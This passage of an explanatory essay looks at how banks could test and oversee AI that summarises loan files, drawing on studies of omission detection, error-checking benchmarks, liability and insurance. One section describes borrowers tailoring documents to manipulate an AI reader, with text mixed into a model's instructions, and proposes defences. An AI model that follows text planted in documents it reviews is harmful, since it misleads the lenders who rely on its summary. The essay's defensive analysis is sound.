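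A lender might still find this guarantee weak. One document in five may lose more than a fifth of its important sentences. The method treats all marked sentences as equal, so the packaging company's notice clause could be among those lost. The bank could ask for every important sentence to be kept, but the text would be longer.

Better scoring shortens the text without weakening the guarantee. In *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the model labelled examples instead of a description of what matters, and averaged four sets of scores. This raised ranking quality, on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.35 to 0.52 for earnings calls and from 0.72 to 0.83 for clauses in confidentiality agreements. The method needs 150 to 440 labelled examples per task, which a mid-sized bank could produce in a few weeks.

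Another approach keeps the AI's summary and shows the reviewer what it may have left out. *OmitEHR* (2026) judges separately whether each sentence in a patient's record belongs in a summary and whether the AI's summary already covers it. It learns what belongs from summaries that clinicians wrote. A bank could train a similar system on old credit memos, though the system would also learn to leave out whatever was routinely missing from those memos.

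*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help with three clinicians in 75 reviews of AI summaries. Working alone, the clinicians noticed 50% of the omissions. With CARE's flags, 79% were either flagged or noticed by the clinician, and a review still took about 11 minutes. That detection rate is one of the better results for any review aid, but it counts omissions that reached the clinicians' attention, whether or not they were corrected. An automated check found that the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without the flags.

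The workload also depends on the length of the document. CARE flagged 26% to 29% of the source sentences for review in short records and 62% to 72% in long ones. It still failed to flag at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents. A bank could plausibly use such flags in place of a full reading of a short lease, but they are far from reliable enough to replace a full reading of a 200-page loan file.

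### Links that lead to the right passage

The Barclays example showed that the same number can appear on a page with a different meaning, so links need testing. OCBC's system looked for each extracted value on the page. For both AI models and all three types of document, at least a third of the values were on the page but wrong. Some were nearly right, such as a television station's name with extra letters. Others were real values from the wrong place, such as the sender's name in the recipient's box.

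Software can check much of what surrounds a number in a table, including the date, unit and company. For sentences, a second model can judge whether the passage supports the claim, and people can measure that model's accuracy on a sample.

A calculated figure needs a link to each of its inputs. The claim that the packaging company's debt is 2.4 times its earnings depends on the debt, the reported EBITDA and the £250,000 add-back, so the memo should link to all three and name the person who accepted the add-back. A statement such as "the company faces no lawsuits" has no passage to link to. The best substitute is a list of the documents the system searched, which lets an officer notice that the board minutes are missing.

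Linking a summary to its source is easiest when the summary consists of sentences copied from the source, as in Kuwahara and colleagues' method, because each sentence already has a location there. A bank that had tested its links on its own files could check a sample of figures instead of opening every page, but it would still need to search for omissions.

### Software that checks the work

With ordinary software doing the arithmetic, the remaining question is whether AI can find the errors that fixed rules miss.

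*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) changed one figure at a time in the accounts of 43 large American companies. AI models then had to classify each set of accounts as consistent or inconsistent. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 mainly Chinese financial documents. Some errors were simple, such as an impossible date, while others took reasoning to detect, such as growth given as 10.9% in a document's text and 5.7% in one of its tables. The table in this section compares the results of these studies with those of CARE's separate check for unsupported statements.

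| Checker | Task | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Changed figures in accounts | 52% | None on 43 clean sets |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same, with realistic rounding | 79% | None on 43 clean sets |
| Nine other AI models | Changed figures in accounts | 98–100% | 95–100% of clean sets |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning errors in documents | 57% | 72% of flags |
| Human reviewers | Reasoning errors in documents | 44% | 15% of flags |
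| GPT-5 mini with the source | Unsupported statements in medical summaries | 83–95% | Roughly half to four-fifths of flags |

Nine models caught nearly every error by flagging nearly everything they checked. Their arithmetic was often correct. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. But the accounts it saw listed only some of the current assets, so the sum didn't need to match the total. The instructions gave the models a checklist of simplified sums, which probably encouraged this mistake, and Panda warns against reading the results as a ranking.

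Fixed rules have the opposite weakness. They caught every mismatch between statements, such as two different figures for net income, but few errors outside the 15 relationships they tested. When Panda doubled the number of rules, the rules caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. A sensible division is to have software test the relationships that must always hold and have AI suggest other problems for a person to judge.

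Even Claude Sonnet 4, which raised no false alarms on 43 clean accounts, could have a false alarm rate of up to about 8%, because the sample is so small. If 40 of 1,000 memos contained an error, a checker this good would catch about 32 of them. At an 8% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 77 sound memos. Fewer than a third of its warnings would then be right, and an officer might soon stop reading them.

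The models in the Chinese study are old. GPT-4o also generated the planted errors, so it may have found them more easily. The drop in performance on longer documents is more worrying for lenders. A score that combines how many errors were caught with how many flags were correct fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words.

Detecting invented statements is much harder when the checker can't see the source. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested methods for this at the bank BNY in *From Tokens to Semantics*. One common method is to ask the model for ten answers and treat disagreement among them as a warning. It failed almost completely on financial summaries, because in 99% of the cases with an invented statement, all ten answers had the same meaning.

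Other methods used the probabilities that the model gave to each word. With GPT-5.4, the best method of any kind rated a faulty financial summary as more likely to be wrong than a sound one 75% of the time, but most methods were close to guessing. Allowing false alarms on 15% of sound summaries instead of 5% caught few extra errors. The test used 171 fictional texts full of similar names and figures, so errors in ordinary summaries may be easier to catch. Either way, a bank that has the loan file should check the memo against it.

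Automatic checks are already good enough to take over arithmetic and comparisons between statements. Before they could take on the first review of a whole memo, a bank would need a checker that catches most material errors in its own files without giving its officers too many warnings.

### Documents written to sway the AI

All the tests above use documents that nobody wrote to deceive an AI. A borrower who knows that an AI will read the application has a reason to tailor it to the AI, and could influence the summary without stating anything false. In 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei* found that some research papers already contained text meant to win favourable reviews from AI.

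The weakness arises because language models receive the bank's instructions and the borrower's documents as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably separate text they should follow from text they should only report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully remove this weakness. Better training can make manipulation harder, but a conformal guarantee doesn't cover manipulation, because someone who tries to mislead the system makes the new case unlike the test cases.

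Banks can limit the damage from manipulation by how they design their systems. The AI that reads a borrower's documents shouldn't be able to approve a loan or send money. Key facts should also come from sources the borrower doesn't control, such as the company register, a credit agency or a call to the largest customer. With these safeguards in place, a bank might let AI alone read routine documents for small loans. Borrowers have more to gain from manipulation when loans are large, which is a reason for a person to keep reading the originals even if the AI makes few mistakes on honest documents.

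### Notice, access and records

A newer model can be better overall and worse at the one task a bank uses it for. In Panda's test, Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the 43 clean sets of accounts, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all 43 under the same instructions. A bank would notice that change right away, but it would probably miss an update that made the system omit slightly more contract clauses.

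Changing the model can also change how well the tools that monitor it work. One of the measures in Pawar and colleagues' study did no better than guessing on financial summaries by GPT-4.1 mini but was the best available for GPT-5.4. A bank therefore needs advance notice of model changes and continued access to the old version while it repeats its tests.

Some tests also need data that vendors may not supply. On questions about finance and law, one detector's score rose from 0.62 to 0.72 when it used the model's three most likely next tokens instead of one. GPT-5.4's interface returned only one. Restricting such data makes it harder for customers to detect errors, though vendors may have good commercial or security reasons for doing so.

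A bank can't rely on running the system again to reconstruct a decision. Huang and colleagues fixed every setting they could control, but still warn that changes on the vendor's servers can shift individual scores between runs. The bank therefore has to save the documents, instructions, model version and output at the time, along with the officer's changes. OCBC's system also saves the reasons behind each acceptance, such as a familiar layout or agreement between two models.

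Contracts and regulation can secure much of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for critical IT services to include audit rights and notice of developments that could seriously affect the service. It is less clear whether a vendor must give notice of an update that keeps the service running but makes it worse at reading leases. A bank should write that requirement into the contract and specify that its own test files will be used to measure any decline. Small banks have little bargaining power over the largest AI companies, so they may need to negotiate together or rely on supervisors.

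### Reporting errors and sharing the losses

An officer who spots a missing notice clause usually corrects the memo and moves on, so nobody else learns that the system tends to drop such clauses. If a fault affects one memo in 2,000, a bank that makes 200 of these loans a year would see it about once a decade, but 50 such banks together would see it about five times a year. Pooling reports of such faults is especially valuable when many banks use the same model.

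Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near-misses from American pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. Banks have less reason to be open, because a report could reveal a weakness to competitors or invite a lawsuit. A similar scheme for banks would need some protection for those who report and a trusted body to remove names.

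Existing reporting duties mainly cover serious events. EU financial firms must report major IT incidents, and the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or breaches of fundamental rights. An omission that an officer caught in time would rarely have to be reported under either rule.

Someone also has to pay for the errors that get through. The firm that uses the AI is usually liable to its customers for them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Whether the firm can recover the money from the AI vendor depends largely on their contract.

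Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the bank pays £50,000 a year and a faulty memo leads to a £1 million loss, the bank would bear at least £950,000 of it. The cap is understandable, since a vendor can't see what each customer does with its output, but it leaves the vendor little financial reason to prevent such errors.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. By that standard, the vendor should pay for errors caused by an unannounced update, and the bank should pay for errors its officers missed because it gave them only ten minutes per memo. Good records make it possible to divide losses this way, because they show which version wrote the memo and how long the officer spent on it.

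New EU rules only partly settle who is liable when AI causes harm. A revised directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, but not a bank's loss on a bad loan. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies, while others are starting to cover it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that also applies to professional liability, which is closer to a lender's risk. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for AI systems that perform well below their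 initial level. Somebody must measure that level first, so a bank that hasn't tested its AI would have trouble buying this cover or proving a claim.

Better models would reduce the number of losses, but vendors, users and insurers would still need to agree on who pays for them. If they did so in advance, a bank could more easily justify letting AI make small, reversible decisions, such as temporarily increasing an overdraft limit.

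### The cost of waiting

Waiting for all these changes would also do harm, because people are slow and make mistakes too. The human reviewers in the Chinese study caught only 44% to 61% of the planted errors, depending on the type of error. He and colleagues also cite a 2024 Gartner survey in which 18% of finance staff said they made errors every day and 59% said they made several a month. Many of those errors were probably trivial, but the same is true of many AI errors.

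In the invented figures for the packaging company's memo, whether delay loses or saves money depends on the cost of an uncaught error. If that cost is £10,000, the AI route is £135 cheaper per memo, so a bank making 200 such loans a year loses £27,000 by waiting another year. If it is £100,000 and officers still catch only 60% of errors, waiting saves the bank £81,000. The case for delegating early is therefore strongest for steps where errors cost little and can be corrected.

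Waiting for a decision can harm applicants in ways that don't appear in the bank's accounts. A company may lose an order while it waits for a loan, and someone who claims asylum may spend months unable to plan a life. A faster decision doesn't help either of them if it is wrong, but a delay that doesn't make the decision more accurate harms them without any benefit.

A bank can avoid much of this dilemma by running the AI on live files while its officers decide without seeing the output. The AI's mistakes then can't affect a borrower, and the bank learns how often the AI would have been wrong on the bank's own documents, which it wouldn't learn by waiting without testing.
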